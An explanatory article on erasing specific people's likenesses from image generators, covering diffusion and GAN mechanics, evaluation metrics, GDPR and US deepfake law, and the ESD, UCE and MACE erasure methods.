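# Erasing specific people from image and video generators while leaving other people intact

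## What does it mean to erase one person from a generative model?

Erasing a person from a generative model means changing a trained image or video generator so that it no longer produces a recognisable likeness of that person, called the target person. The model should still depict everyone else, called the retained people, as it did before. This is also known as unlearning, or as concept erasure when the thing to remove could also be a painter's style or a company logo.

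Research on erasing individual people is recent. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024) were the first to define it as a separate task, in *Generative Unlearning for Any Identity*. They were worried about deepfakes, which are believable pictures of real people in situations that never happened. Some of the people in such pictures want the generator itself to change, and in some places data-protection law gives them a basis for asking. This is hard to do because a generator consists of hundreds of millions of numerical weights, with no separate set for each person. The weights that draw one person's nose and jaw also draw other people's.

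### Diffusion models

Diffusion models are the dominant kind of image generator. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, call them "nothing more than image denoisers", which is close to the literal truth. During training, a program takes a clean picture x, picks a random noise level t and mixes in random noise ε:

x′ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here aₜ runs from 1, which leaves the picture clean, down to 0, which leaves only noise. The network receives the mixture x′ and predicts the noise in it, and the program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error of that prediction. Early Stable Diffusion, the openly available model behind much of the erasure research, was trained this way on 160 million pictures. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, has the network predict the noise, removes some of it, and repeats.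 A few dozen rounds can be enough.

Denoising an image pixel by pixel takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reduced it by denoising a compressed version of the image instead. An encoder converts each training picture into a much smaller grid of numbers (the latent), the model denoises that grid, and a decoder turns the finished grid into a picture in a single pass. Stable Diffusion works this way.

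The prompt comes in from the side. A text encoder turns the words into a sequence of vectors, 77 of them in Stable Diffusion, and these reach the picture through the cross-attention layers. In the standard description, given for instance in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the half-finished picture supplies queries and the prompt supplies keys and values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

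Each location in the picture has a query, which the layer compares with the key of every prompt vector to get a score. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of a key, to keep them in a sensible range, and the softmax turns them into weights that add up to one. The location then receives a mix of the values in those proportions. If the prompt names a politician, this is how the name influences the patch of noise where a head is forming. Two learned matrices compute the keys and values from the prompt vectors, so editing those matrices changes how a name affects the image. Most erasure methods edit this part of the model.

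A name's influence on the picture often lies outside the vectors for the name itself. In *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, Kim and No (2026) took prompts that reliably make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce a training picture, blanked out the vectors for the prompts' own words, and got much the same pictures as before. The text encoder had already gathered the meaning of the sentence into the vector for the end-of-text marker, and the padding after a short prompt repeats that marker dozens of times.

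### GANs

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is an older design that generates a face in a single pass. Developers train a generator against a second network, which is trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones, and then keep the generator. The generator turns a latent code, which is a list of numbers, into a picture. In EG3D, the face GAN that Seo and colleagues used for their erasing, a small network first maps random noise to a latent code w. The generator G turns w into features of a head, and a renderer R draws the head from a camera position c, so the picture is R(G(w); c). Small changes to w produce a similar-looking person, and the average of all codes produces an average face.

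Inversion reverses this process. A separate network E takes a photo x and returns the code w = E(x), from which the generator can rebuild the face. Seo and colleagues stress that the person in the photo need not have appeared in the training data. A generator that has learned faces in general can draw a new one if it is given the code.

### How a real person gets into the picture

The most familiar way to get a person's likeness from a model is to prompt it with their name. Given the prompt "A Photograph of Barack Obama", Stable Diffusion produces a recognisable picture of him. Nasr and colleagues concluded that the picture was not a copy, because the four nearest training images were all far from it by their measure of pixel distance. The model had learned his likeness from many captioned photos and could generate new pictures of him. This works mainly for famous people, and not for all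 of them. For *EMMA*, a benchmark for concept erasure, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) drew 300 names at random from a list of 2,300 celebrities and had to exclude those Stable Diffusion could not draw reliably.

The second route starts from a photo and works for anybody. GAN inversion is one version of it. Among diffusion models, a good example is Arc2Face, which *PIU* (Hernandez Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues, 2026) uses as its test bed for erasing people. Arc2Face takes no free text. A face recogniser converts the photo into a face embedding, a list of 512 numbers that lies close to the embeddings of other photos of the same person and apart from those of different people. The program inserts the embedding into the fixed sentence "photo of a … person", where a describing word would go, and it then passes through the text encoder and the cross-attention layers like any other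 prompt. A photo-based generator like this has no name to block, because the identity enters as a point in a continuous space, surrounded by other people's points.

A model can also memorise a particular training picture and reproduce it almost unchanged. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training set, generated 500 pictures for each (175 million in all) and looked for prompts that kept producing nearly the same picture whatever the starting noise. They confirmed 94 extracted training pictures by pixel distance and about 15 more by eye, and reported a total of 109. In 58% of the extracted pictures, the main subject was a recognisable person. For example, the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" returned her Wikipedia portrait.

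That result matters as history and as a warning, but it should not dominate how we think about the problem, because most people who object to a generator object to the new pictures it can make of them, which don't require a memorised photo. The search found very few memorised pictures even though it targeted the most likely cases, and most of those it found had at least a hundred near-duplicates in the training data. Imagen, a larger Google model, did worse, with 23 memorised pictures among its 1,000 most-duplicated prompts. Kim and No report that near-exact copying largely disappeared in Stable Diffusion 2.1, apparently by accident, because its new text encoder no longer filled the padding with repeats of the end-of-text marker. They add that nobody had yet systematically checked two newer models, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, for such copying.

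### Two demands

Seo and colleagues gave the task two objectives, and later work has kept both. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) write them as conditions on the edited generator in *SUGAR*, a method for erasing many people from a face GAN. For every latent code of a target person, the new image should not resemble the person in the image that the original generator produced from that code. The new image should stay close to the original for every retained person's code.

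Erasing one person is trivial if the model may stop drawing faces altogether, and preserving everyone else is trivial if the model may stay unchanged. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) observes that unlearning in general can also succeed by removing so much that the model can no longer produce anything useful, though it is hard to call that targeted.

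So the methods have to trade one against the other, usually in the open. The training objective in *PIU* is a plain sum:

L_total = L_forget + λ · L_preserve

L_forget is large while the target person's face embedding still steers the model towards that person. L_preserve measures how much the edited model's noise predictions for retained people differ from those of a frozen copy of the original model. The number λ sets the weight of L_preserve relative to L_forget. If λ is too high, the model can still generate the target person, and if it is too low, the model's images of other people start to change.

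The first demand implies two things. One is that the edit must erase the person, so it achieves very little if it spoils the output for one photo but the person's other photos still work as inputs. Seo and colleagues therefore erase from a single photo and then test with other photos of the same person, and *LEGATO* (2026), a later method for the same face GAN, keeps that test. The other is that the edited model still has to draw something when a user asks for the target person. Many papers call this replacement the anchor. Seo and colleagues considered a random face and even a non-human image before they settled on a replacement derived from the average face, while *PIU* sends the target person's embedding to a different identity. The choice of anchor affects how thoroughly the target person is erased and which other people are affected.

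### What "removal" can refer to

A person who asks a company to remove them from its model could mean several different operations. Bogen and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and legal scholars, argue that much of the confusion about unlearning comes from treating these operations as interchangeable. They mainly distinguish between removing the influence of training data and suppressing outputs.

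The only dependable way to remove a training photo's influence is to delete the photo from the dataset and train a new model, because nobody can find the part of the finished weights that came from that photo. Retraining a modern generator for each request would be far too expensive, although a company could batch requests. Even after retraining, the model may still be able to draw the person. Bogen and colleagues point to CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it without unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse. Some personal snapshots with Mickey in them remained in the training data, and the model can still draw him. The problem is worse for faces, since GAN inversion can reconstruct people who were never in the training set. A company could therefore truthfully certify that it holds no trace of someone's photos and still run a service that generates images of that person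 on request.

Cutting the link between a name and a face takes far less work. It changes how the name affects the image through cross-attention, so that the prompt produces some other person. Wei and colleagues observe that many concept-erasure methods concentrate on this link. When they tested prompts that described an erased concept without naming it, the concept often came back. Such a prompt might identify a head of state by office and years in power. Cutting the link also gives no protection when a generator starts from a photo, because the name plays no part.

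Removing the model's ability to render the face is a deeper change. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes between methods that steer a model away from a concept and methods that make the concept itself an improbable output. Steering may leave the knowledge in the weights, where a different input can reach it. The second, more destructive kind of method makes the knowledge harder to reach but is more likely to damage neighbouring concepts. The paper studied objects and art styles, so applying this distinction to people is an inference, though a natural one. A person's neighbours are lookalikes whom the model should still be able to render, and whose faces lie close to the target person's in the model's or a face recogniser's representation.

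A filter leaves the model unchanged and instead refuses certain prompts or blocks finished pictures that show a particular person. Bogen and colleagues use the example of Spiderman to point out that a filter has to be able to identify what it blocks. To keep a private person's face out of the output, the operator would have to store a photo or face embedding of someone who asked to be removed.

Of these operations, cutting the name's link to the face and removing the ability to render the face count as erasure, because both modify a trained model to change whom it can depict. Bogen and colleagues would class both as suppression, and they think such methods have more in common with alignment (training a model to behave as its developers want) than with unlearning. Their complaint about the vocabulary is fair, and it also means that a developer who reports a successful erasure has usually made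 no claim about the training data.

### How researchers score the result

The usual measure for faces is identity similarity. A face recogniser turns two pictures into face embeddings a and b, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A score near 1 suggests the same person and a score near 0 suggests unrelated people. The meaning of scores in between depends on the recogniser. Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues tested ArcFace, the recogniser built into Arc2Face, on about 28,000 celebrity photos, matching each with the most similar other photo in the collection. The scores clustered around 0.8, where the match was another photo of the same person, and around 0.25, where it was a different person. Scores between the two clusters were rarest near 0.4, and above 0.6 the two photos almost always showed the same person.

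Now take their main result, an average over 50 target people whom they erased one at a time. Before the edit, pictures that Arc2Face made of the target person had an identity similarity of 0.78 to that person's real photos, and the figure for retained people was 0.75. After the edit the target's score was 0.31 and the retained people's was 0.72. The target person has dropped from the same-person heap to roughly the level of a close stranger, and the others have barely moved. (The comparison is rough, because the results use an average embedding for each person and the calibration used single photos.)

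Setting λ to zero in a smaller trial with ten target people removed the preservation term. The target's score fell to 0.05, but the score for retained people also fell, to 0.23. Their pictures had drifted towards the replacement, to which they now had a similarity of 0.40.

Nguyen and colleagues caution that no particular score marks the point where viewers start to see a different person, so a low score is evidence of erasure but does not define it.

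For people whom users generate by name, researchers often use a celebrity classifier instead, a program that looks at a face and picks a name from a fixed list. Wei and colleagues chose their celebrities from the list used by the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, which covers 2,300 people. They define erasing ability as the share of prompts for the target that produce images the classifier no longer recognizes as the target, and retaining ability as the share of prompts for other people that produce images it identifies correctly. These scores are easy to understand and compare across methods, but the classifier can't identify anyone who isn't on its list, which includes most of the people who might ask for erasure.

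Neither measure shows whether the pictures have become ugly, so papers also report the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares a batch of generated pictures with a batch of reference pictures. An image-recognition network converts each picture into a list of features, and FID measures how much the two batches differ in the average of those features and in how the features vary together. A lower score is better. Wei and colleagues, for example, use 40,504 everyday photographs from a standard collection as their reference. FID doesn't measure who is in a picture, so a generator that replaced every retained person with an equally lifelike stranger could still get an excellent score.

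## What can a person legally demand?

Someone who discovers that an image generator can draw her might want the developer to delete her photos from the training set, the model to stop depicting her, or a website to take down a particular fake. Different laws apply to these requests. EU data-protection law gives her a decent claim to have her photos deleted. In the United States, a federal statute requires platforms to take down intimate fakes, and state laws can help with some other fakes. Her position is much weaker if she wants the model itself to stop depicting her, which is the purpose of erasure methods. Data-protection law comes closest to supporting that demand, and only under certain conditions.

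### The right to erasure, step by step

The right to erasure, also called the right to be forgotten, comes from Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It belongs to the "data subject", the living person whom the data identify or could identify. That person sends the request to the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. An image generator can have several controllers. The company that trained the model has the training photos, while a company that runs it as a service has the photos that users upload and perhaps the generated images.

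She also needs one of the six grounds in Article 17, four of which rarely help here. She can withdraw her consent, but a developer who scraped her photo from the web probably never asked for it. One ground covers data that a controller must erase under some other law, and another covers data that online services collected from children. She could argue that the developer no longer needs her photo now that training is over, but a developer who plans to train the next model on the same collection will disagree. The two useful grounds are that she objects to the processing and that the processing was unlawful from the start.

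Both usually depend on "legitimate interest", the legal basis that a developer without consent is most likely to use. The main guidance on how this works for AI is the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Board brings together the EU's national regulators, and it wrote the Opinion for them to follow when they investigate particular models. The Opinion confirms that people have a right to object whenever a company relies on legitimate interest. The objection must be based on the person's own situation, so a general dislike of AI may not be enough, while a history of strangers making fake pictures of her probably is. The company must then stop using her data unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests.

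To decide whether the processing was lawful in the first place, a regulator goes through three steps:

- The company's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real.
- The processing must be necessary for that interest, with no less intrusive way to achieve it.
- The person's own interests and rights must not outweigh the company's interest.

The third step is the hard one for faces. The EDPB suggests that regulators consider whether the photo was public, what privacy settings the website offered, whether the person had any relationship with the company, and whether she knew the photo was online. They can also count safeguards in the company's favour, including controls against deepfakes. If the company fails any step, it has no legal basis under this heading, and she can ask for deletion on the ground that the processing was unlawful.

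The Opinion does not analyse the GDPR's stricter rules for sensitive data, which cover biometric data used to identify a person. Those rules do not normally cover ordinary photos. A face embedding is harder to classify, because a face recogniser computes it to tell people apart, but a photo-based generator uses it to draw a person rather than identify her.

A controller can refuse a request made on valid grounds if it needs the data for a purpose that Article 17 protects, such as freedom of expression and information, public health, legal claims, or compliance with a legal obligation. A developer might argue that freedom of expression requires letting users caricature a prime minister. That argument is much weaker for a private person whom nobody has a public reason to depict. National law can narrow the right further, as the Irish Data Protection Commission explains in *The right to erasure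 (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*.

Another exception covers public-interest archives, scientific or historical research, and statistics, but only where erasure would make the work impossible or seriously impair it. Deleting one person's photos from a developer's collection of many millions would rarely do that. An archive of a single politician's portraits would have a better case.

Article 17 protects people least against copies. A controller who has made personal data public must take "reasonable steps" to tell other controllers about an erasure request, allowing for cost and available technology. If openly published weights count as personal data, their developer would have to take those steps, but Article 17 doesn't require the developer to retrieve every downloaded copy.

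### Do model weights count as personal data?

These rights cover personal data, so they apply to the model itself only if it contains some. Regulators have disagreed about whether it does. Nils Lölfing, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, notes that Hamburg's data-protection commissioner tried to answer the question before the EDPB did. The commissioner's 2024 discussion paper argued that large language models store no personal data, so people can exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model.

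The EDPB did not accept this as a general rule. It accepts that a model holds parameters rather than records that anyone could look up, but it thinks personal information can remain "absorbed" in those parameters. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, both the risk that someone extracts their data from the weights and the risk that a query produces it, intentionally or not, are insignificant. A regulator has to consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data, given the cost, time and available technology.

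This test is demanding for a published image generator because anyone can download the weights and try any attack on them, whereas only employees can attack an internal model. An output filter may reduce what people can extract through queries, but it doesn't stop someone who has the weights. Testing against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. If the company can't document that its measures worked, the regulator may conclude that the company has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

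Some models cannot be anonymous because their purpose is to produce a particular person's data, so no further inquiry is needed. The EDPB's example is a generative model fine-tuned on one individual's recordings to mimic their voice. An add-on trained on photos of one actress so that an image generator can draw her seems to be the equivalent for faces.

Early Stable Diffusion would probably fail the anonymity test too. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" reproduced her portrait. Because the risk must be insignificant for *every* data subject, one such case could make the whole model fail. The new pictures of Barack Obama are less clear-cut, because they copy no particular photo. But the EDPB includes information that a model has inferred statistically, even inaccurately, and a recognisable new portrait generated from his name seems to fit that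 description.

The law is less helpful to most people who might ask for erasure, because they are worried about generators that can draw a person from a photo even if she was not in the training data. The EDPB's test covers only people whose data was used in training, so anyone else has no obvious claim that the weights contain her data. A photo of her that a user uploads is still her personal data, and the face embedding and finished picture most likely are too. She can ask whoever controls them to delete them, but deletion does not change how well the model can draw her. A user who makes the picture at home for purely private purposes falls outside the GDPR.

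Seo and colleagues designed identity erasure to also cover people outside the training set. This makes the method useful to a private person, but her legal claim against the model is weakest when she is not in the training set.

Early copyright rulings differ on whether a model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025 the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of its training pictures, because the model does not store them. A week later a Munich court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that a language model contained reproductions of song lyrics it had memorised. Both were first-instance rulings and neither applied the GDPR, but their reasoning could still matter to a judge deciding whether somebody's face is "in" a set of weights.

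### What a regulator can order

If a developer trained a model unlawfully, the EDPB says the regulator can choose from remedies that include fines, a temporary limit on the processing, and erasure of the part of the dataset that the developer had no right to use. Where partial erasure isn't possible, the regulator may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. It can order erasure even if nobody has requested it.

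The order has to be proportionate, though. Regulators weigh the risk to people, the seriousness of the infringement, the amount of data involved and whether the remedy is technically and financially feasible. They may also consider alternatives, such as retraining. A regulator seems very unlikely to order the destruction of a general-purpose image generator over one person's holiday photos, but would be more likely to do so if the model was built on an enormous unlawful collection of faces.

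The EDPB expects a company that obtains a model from another developer to check where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has already found an infringement. How detailed the check must be depends on the risk. Filters that the company cannot switch off may count in its favour. The developer may also have to notify the company about data that the developer has erased.

If a developer used personal data unlawfully but then made the model anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to running the model and that the earlier breach should not affect its later use. Erasing one person, or even a thousand, doesn't make the model anonymous, because the developer would still have to show that nobody could extract personal data about anyone else in the training data.

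How regulators will use all this is hard to predict. Lölfing counted 16 appearances of "case by case" in the Opinion and 161 of "may" or "might", and expects national regulators to diverge. A more ambitious request might resemble one already made about text. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's regulator that ChatGPT had falsely said a Norwegian man murdered his own children. It asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model to stop producing such results. The complaint relied on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, which someone shown in a fake picture might also try to use.

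### Does the GDPR require companies to unlearn people?

Technical papers often state flatly that the law requires erasure from models. *IREU* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026), which presents a method for photo-based portrait generators, says the GDPR obliges model owners to carry out erasure on users' request, and concludes that protection must move from changing photos to changing models. *Unlearning the Unpromptable* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) says the right to be forgotten places "strong obligations" on providers to support unlearning, including for faces that no prompt can single out.

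The GDPR contains an enforceable right to erasure, and that right can apply to a model. But it doesn't automatically create a duty to make the model unlearn someone. The person needs one of the grounds in Article 17, and none of the exceptions can apply. The model's weights must also contain her personal data, and the EDPB leaves that to be decided model by model. Even then, Article 17 entitles her to erasure of the data, but it doesn't prescribe a technique or guarantee that the model will be unable to draw her.

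The EDPB lists unlearning among the measures that a company may adopt voluntarily to improve its position in the legitimate-interest test. It suggests letting people report that a model has memorised their data and explain how to reproduce the problem, so that the company can assess "relevant unlearning techniques". It also suggests using post-training techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data", which it includes among measures that go "beyond what is required by law". Its list also includes offering an unconditional opt-out before training and granting erasure requests even where no legal ground applies. Since the EDPB presents these measures as voluntary, the law presumably does not always require them.

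However, the EDPB adds that some of the measures it lists may be compulsory in particular circumstances. Suppose a model reliably reproduces a woman's portrait, the developer had no right to use the photo, and retraining would cost millions. A regulator could well decide that modifying the weights is the proportionate remedy. So the GDPR can lead to a duty to unlearn, but that duty would come from the facts of the case, not from the request alone.

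It is also doubtful that the methods would meet the GDPR's requirements. Shi and colleagues change only the image encoder, which turns the input photo into numbers for the generator, and leave the diffusion model unchanged. That can be a sensible way to stop a service from drawing someone. But if the diffusion model had retained information from that person's photos during training, the weights holding it would stay the same, and anyone with the original encoder could reinstall it.

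Lee and colleagues change the diffusion model itself by training it towards a surrogate, an edited version of the target picture with a different identity. They explain this choice with a simple regression model, comparing the deletion of one data point with its replacement by a similar one. Deletion removes the point's influence exactly, but a nearby replacement can move the fitted line less. This is a good argument for using a surrogate to keep other people's pictures intact, but it doesn't show that the result matches a model that never saw the photo, which would matter to a lawyer who wanted proof of deletion.

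Unlearning papers would be more accurate if they stated in their introductions that the GDPR sometimes requires a company to erase personal data, that some models contain such data, and that unlearning is one possible response, though proving that it worked is a separate problem.

### Deleting the photos may not change the pictures

Even if the woman wins outright and the developer retrains without her photos, the new model may still draw her, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. They distinguish between information contained in particular training examples and information a model infers from patterns across many examples. Deleting examples removes the first kind, but the second can survive because other examples support the same patterns.

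The developer may also fail to find every photo of her. Some may be filed under other people's names, and others may show her in the background of somebody else's wedding photos.

Conversely, suppressing her picture doesn't satisfy a demand for deletion. Bogen and colleagues add that a model is distinct from the uses people make of its outputs. A false caption can turn an innocent portrait into a fake, and no edit to the weights can prevent that. They recommend treating unlearning as one tool among several and judging it by a standard of reasonable best efforts rather than a guarantee.

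A defender of erasure methods could argue that suppression is a remedy in its own right, because people who complain about deepfakes seldom care about the training set and suppression directly addresses what they want, which is for the pictures to stop. The EDPB gives this argument some legal support, since it lists both techniques that remove data and techniques that suppress it as safeguards a regulator may take into account. But the argument doesn't show that suppression is the same as removal, and a company that has done one should not tell the person that it has done the other.

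### Taking down a fake

A takedown demand avoids most of these difficulties because the person points to a picture at a particular web address and doesn't have to prove anything about a model's weights or training data.

The main federal law in the United States is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz's Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake 'Revenge Porn'* summarised its two parts while it was still a bill. The Act makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, and requires social media platforms to run a process for removing them. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act covers publication and hosting, so it applies to a generator's outputs but doesn't require changes to the model. It also doesn't cover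 fakes that are embarrassing or defamatory but not intimate.

Americans depend largely on state law for protection against those fakes. Many states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control certain uses, often commercial, of their name and likeness. The law firm Manatt, in *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), calls these laws a patchwork and notes that some, such as California's, specifically address digital replicas. The state laws mostly concern how people use a likeness, but Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 also covers anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's likeness or voice without permission.

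The NO FAKES bill would create a similar right nationally. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office announced in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026) that the Senate Judiciary Committee had approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026. Six days later the committee reported it to the full Senate with a replacement text. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

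The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), in the version its sponsors introduced in May, would give every individual a property right in their voice and visual likeness. It concerns "digital replicas", meaning highly realistic computer-generated representations that people can readily identify as a particular individual. Unlike the GDPR, it covers the dead as well as the living. The right would last for ten years after death, and heirs who kept using the likeness publicly could renew it for up to 70. A licence to use a living person's likeness could last at most ten years.

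Making an unauthorised replica available to the public would create liability. So would distributing a product if any one of these is true:

- Its primary design purpose is to produce unauthorised replicas of a specifically identified person.
- It has only limited commercially significant use apart from that.
- Its maker markets it for that purpose.

The bill then shields the makers of all other products from liability for the replicas that their users publish. The maker of a small add-on advertised as a way to generate one particular singer could be liable, but the maker of a general-purpose image generator that can draw the same singer along with thousands of other people ordinarily would not be. Most erasure research is about general-purpose models, and the bill wouldn't require anyone to erase a person from them.

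Its takedown rules also show that removing a picture doesn't stop a model from making another. After a valid notice, a site that hosts users' uploads would have to remove the replica and any later uploads that match its "digital fingerprint", which identifies one specific piece of material. A newly generated picture of the same woman would have a different fingerprint, so she would have to send another notice.

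News, documentary, commentary, satire and parody are exempt, unless the replica shows sexually explicit conduct. In Manatt's view, the most important change in the 2026 version is a procedure for people who think a site wrongly removed their material. They could file a notarised counter-notice, and the site could restore the material after at least 14 days unless the other side sued. A knowingly false counter-notice would cost at least $25,000.

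In 2025 the Danish government proposed amending copyright law to protect everyone, famous or not, against others sharing realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice without consent. The protection would continue for 50 years after death, with exceptions for parody and satire. Because the proposal concerns the sharing of imitations, a person could use it to act against a fake but could not use it to demand changes to the generator that made it.

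The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide generators to make their systems mark synthetic pictures and video in a machine-readable way. People who use a system to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. A correctly labelled deepfake can satisfy these disclosure rules even if the person it shows never agreed to it.

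## How is a person erased from a model that is prompted by name?

Most methods for erasing a named person change the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers so that the name produces something else. They differ in how they find the new weights and in what they put in the person's place.

Researchers developed ESD, UCE and MACE in 2023 and 2024 on early versions of Stable Diffusion. These methods are now dated, but later papers still reuse their equations and compare results with theirs.

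### ESD: training the model to steer away

Stable Diffusion normally exaggerates the effect of a prompt. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt c and once with a blank prompt, and the program pushes the result further in the direction of the difference:

ε̃ = ε(xₜ, t) + α [ε(xₜ, c, t) − ε(xₜ, t)], where α > 1

The part in brackets is what the prompt adds to the picture. If the prompt is "Barack Obama", that part contains whatever makes the emerging face look like his.

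Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, reversed the sign in front of the brackets and trained the result into the model. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs the target's name but no photos. The program makes two copies of the model, freezes one (θ*) and trains the other (θ). At each training step, the trainable copy partly generates a picture from the name. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that picture with the name and without it, and the two predictions give the training target:

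ε_θ(xₜ, c, t) ← ε_θ*(xₜ, t) − η [ε_θ*(xₜ, c, t) − ε_θ*(xₜ, t)]

The program adjusts θ over 1,000 steps to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. *CRCE* (2025) gives the full formula for this loss.

The number η sets how strongly the name pushes the picture away from the person. With η = 0, the name would have no effect, as if the prompt were blank. With η = 1, the usual setting, the name pushes away from the person as strongly as it used to push towards them. The edited model should generate a picture x with a probability proportional to P(x) / P(c | x)^η, so the more closely the original model associates a picture with the name, the less likely the edited model is to generate it.

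Stronger erasure does more damage to the model's other images. When Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity with the erasure strength, η, set to 1, they removed 83% of it and reduced a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%. With η set to 10, they removed 92% of the nudity but reduced that accuracy by 34%.

The result also depends on which weights the program trains. Training only the cross-attention layers (the ESD-x variant) removed Van Gogh's style when the prompt mentioned him and barely changed other painters' styles. Training all the other layers (ESD-u) also removed parts of his style from other painters' pictures. ESD-x is the natural choice for erasing a named person, but it mostly breaks the link between the name and the face.

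Gandikota and colleagues tested ESD on styles, nudity and objects, not on individual people. It erased some objects only partly. When ESD was used to erase "church" and "parachute", the model still drew parachutes without ribs and often drew churches without crosses. Erasing a person might similarly remove a trademark haircut and leave the face.

### UCE: solving for the weights in one step

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (UCE), a follow-up to ESD by Gandikota and a partly different group, requires no training. It uses the text vectors that enter the cross-attention layers to solve directly for new key and value matrices.

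Let W be one of these matrices. The columns of C₁ are the text vectors for the people to erase, C∗ holds the vectors for their replacements, and C₀ holds the vectors for everything the model should retain. UCE looks for the change Δ that minimises a sum of squares, which Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, write as:

‖(W + Δ)C₁ − WC∗‖² + ‖(W + Δ)C₀ − WC₀‖²

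The first term is small when the edited matrix treats the target's name as the original matrix treated the replacement. The second is small when everything in C₀ gets the same treatment as before. Setting the derivative to zero gives the new matrix:

W′ = W (C∗C₁ᵀ + C₀C₀ᵀ) (C₁C₁ᵀ + C₀C₀ᵀ)⁻¹

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) derive the same kind of solution step by step in *MACE*. They note that the matrix on the right must have an inverse, which is almost certain when the retained vectors come from a large collection of everyday captions. A penalty on any change to W guarantees it. The experiments in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), for example, run UCE with weights of 1 for erasing, 1 for preserving and 0.5 for regularisation.

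Rearranging the formula shows where side effects come from. Suppose there is one target with vector c₁ and replacement c∗, and write K for the matrix that UCE inverts. For any other text vector c, the edit changes the output by:

(W′ − W)c = W(c∗ − c₁) · (c₁ᵀK⁻¹c)

The first factor is the shift from the target to the replacement, which is the same for everyone. The second is a number measuring how much c resembles the target's vector in ways that the retained set doesn't already constrain. Ideally it would be close to 1 for the target and 0 for everyone else. It may well not be 0 for a person with a similar name or career, and then that person's name also moves part of the way to the replacement.

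UCE is fast because it never generates an image. Sun and colleagues timed it at 2.1 seconds for erasing 100 people, compared with half an hour for ESD.

### MACE: one adapter for each person

A text encoder spreads a name's meaning over the whole prompt, and neither ESD nor UCE handles this properly. When Lu and colleagues replaced the vector for "puppy" in a prompt with the vector for the end-of-text marker, the model still generated a puppy. An edit that changes only the name's vectors can therefore leave the person in the picture.

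MACE (mass concept erasure) handles this with a least-squares edit like UCE's, but applies it to the words around the name. In "a photo of Bill Clinton", the edit changes the keys and values for "a photo of" to what they would be if a generic phrase replaced the name. It doesn't change the name's own vectors, to avoid affecting other people who share part of the name.

The name itself is the job of a small adapter, one for each person. MACE uses a common type called LoRA, which represents the change to a large matrix as the product of two thin ones, so there are few numbers to train. The original model generates eight pictures of the target, and a segmentation program marks the area that the person occupies. Training then minimises

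Σ ‖A ⊙ M‖²

where A is the map of how much attention each location pays to the name, M is the mask of the person's area, and ⊙ multiplies them location by location. After 50 training steps the name has little influence on the part of the picture where the face forms.

Lu and colleagues concentrate this training on noise levels between about 200 and 400, on a scale where 1,000 is pure noise. Earlier in generation, before the identity emerges, the picture is only a vague outline that could become anyone, and changing the predictions for Bill Clinton at that stage would also affect other people called Bill.

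Finally, MACE merges the adapters into one set of weights. Averaging the adapters makes them interfere with each other, so MACE solves another least-squares problem to find a single matrix that processes each target's text as that person's adapter would and ordinary text as the original model did.

### The 100-celebrity test

MACE also introduced what has become the standard test for erasing many people. Lu and colleagues chose 200 celebrities whom Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws well enough for the GIPHY Celebrity Detector to identify reliably. They erased 100 of them and tried to keep the other 100. Let A_e be the share of pictures in which the detector still recognises an erased person, and A_r the share in which it correctly recognises a retained one. The overall score is the harmonic mean of erasure and preservation:

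H = 2 / [1 / (1 − A_e) + 1 / A_r]

A harmonic mean stays low if either part is low, so a method can't score well by erasing everybody or nobody. Unedited Stable Diffusion scored 6.79 out of 100.

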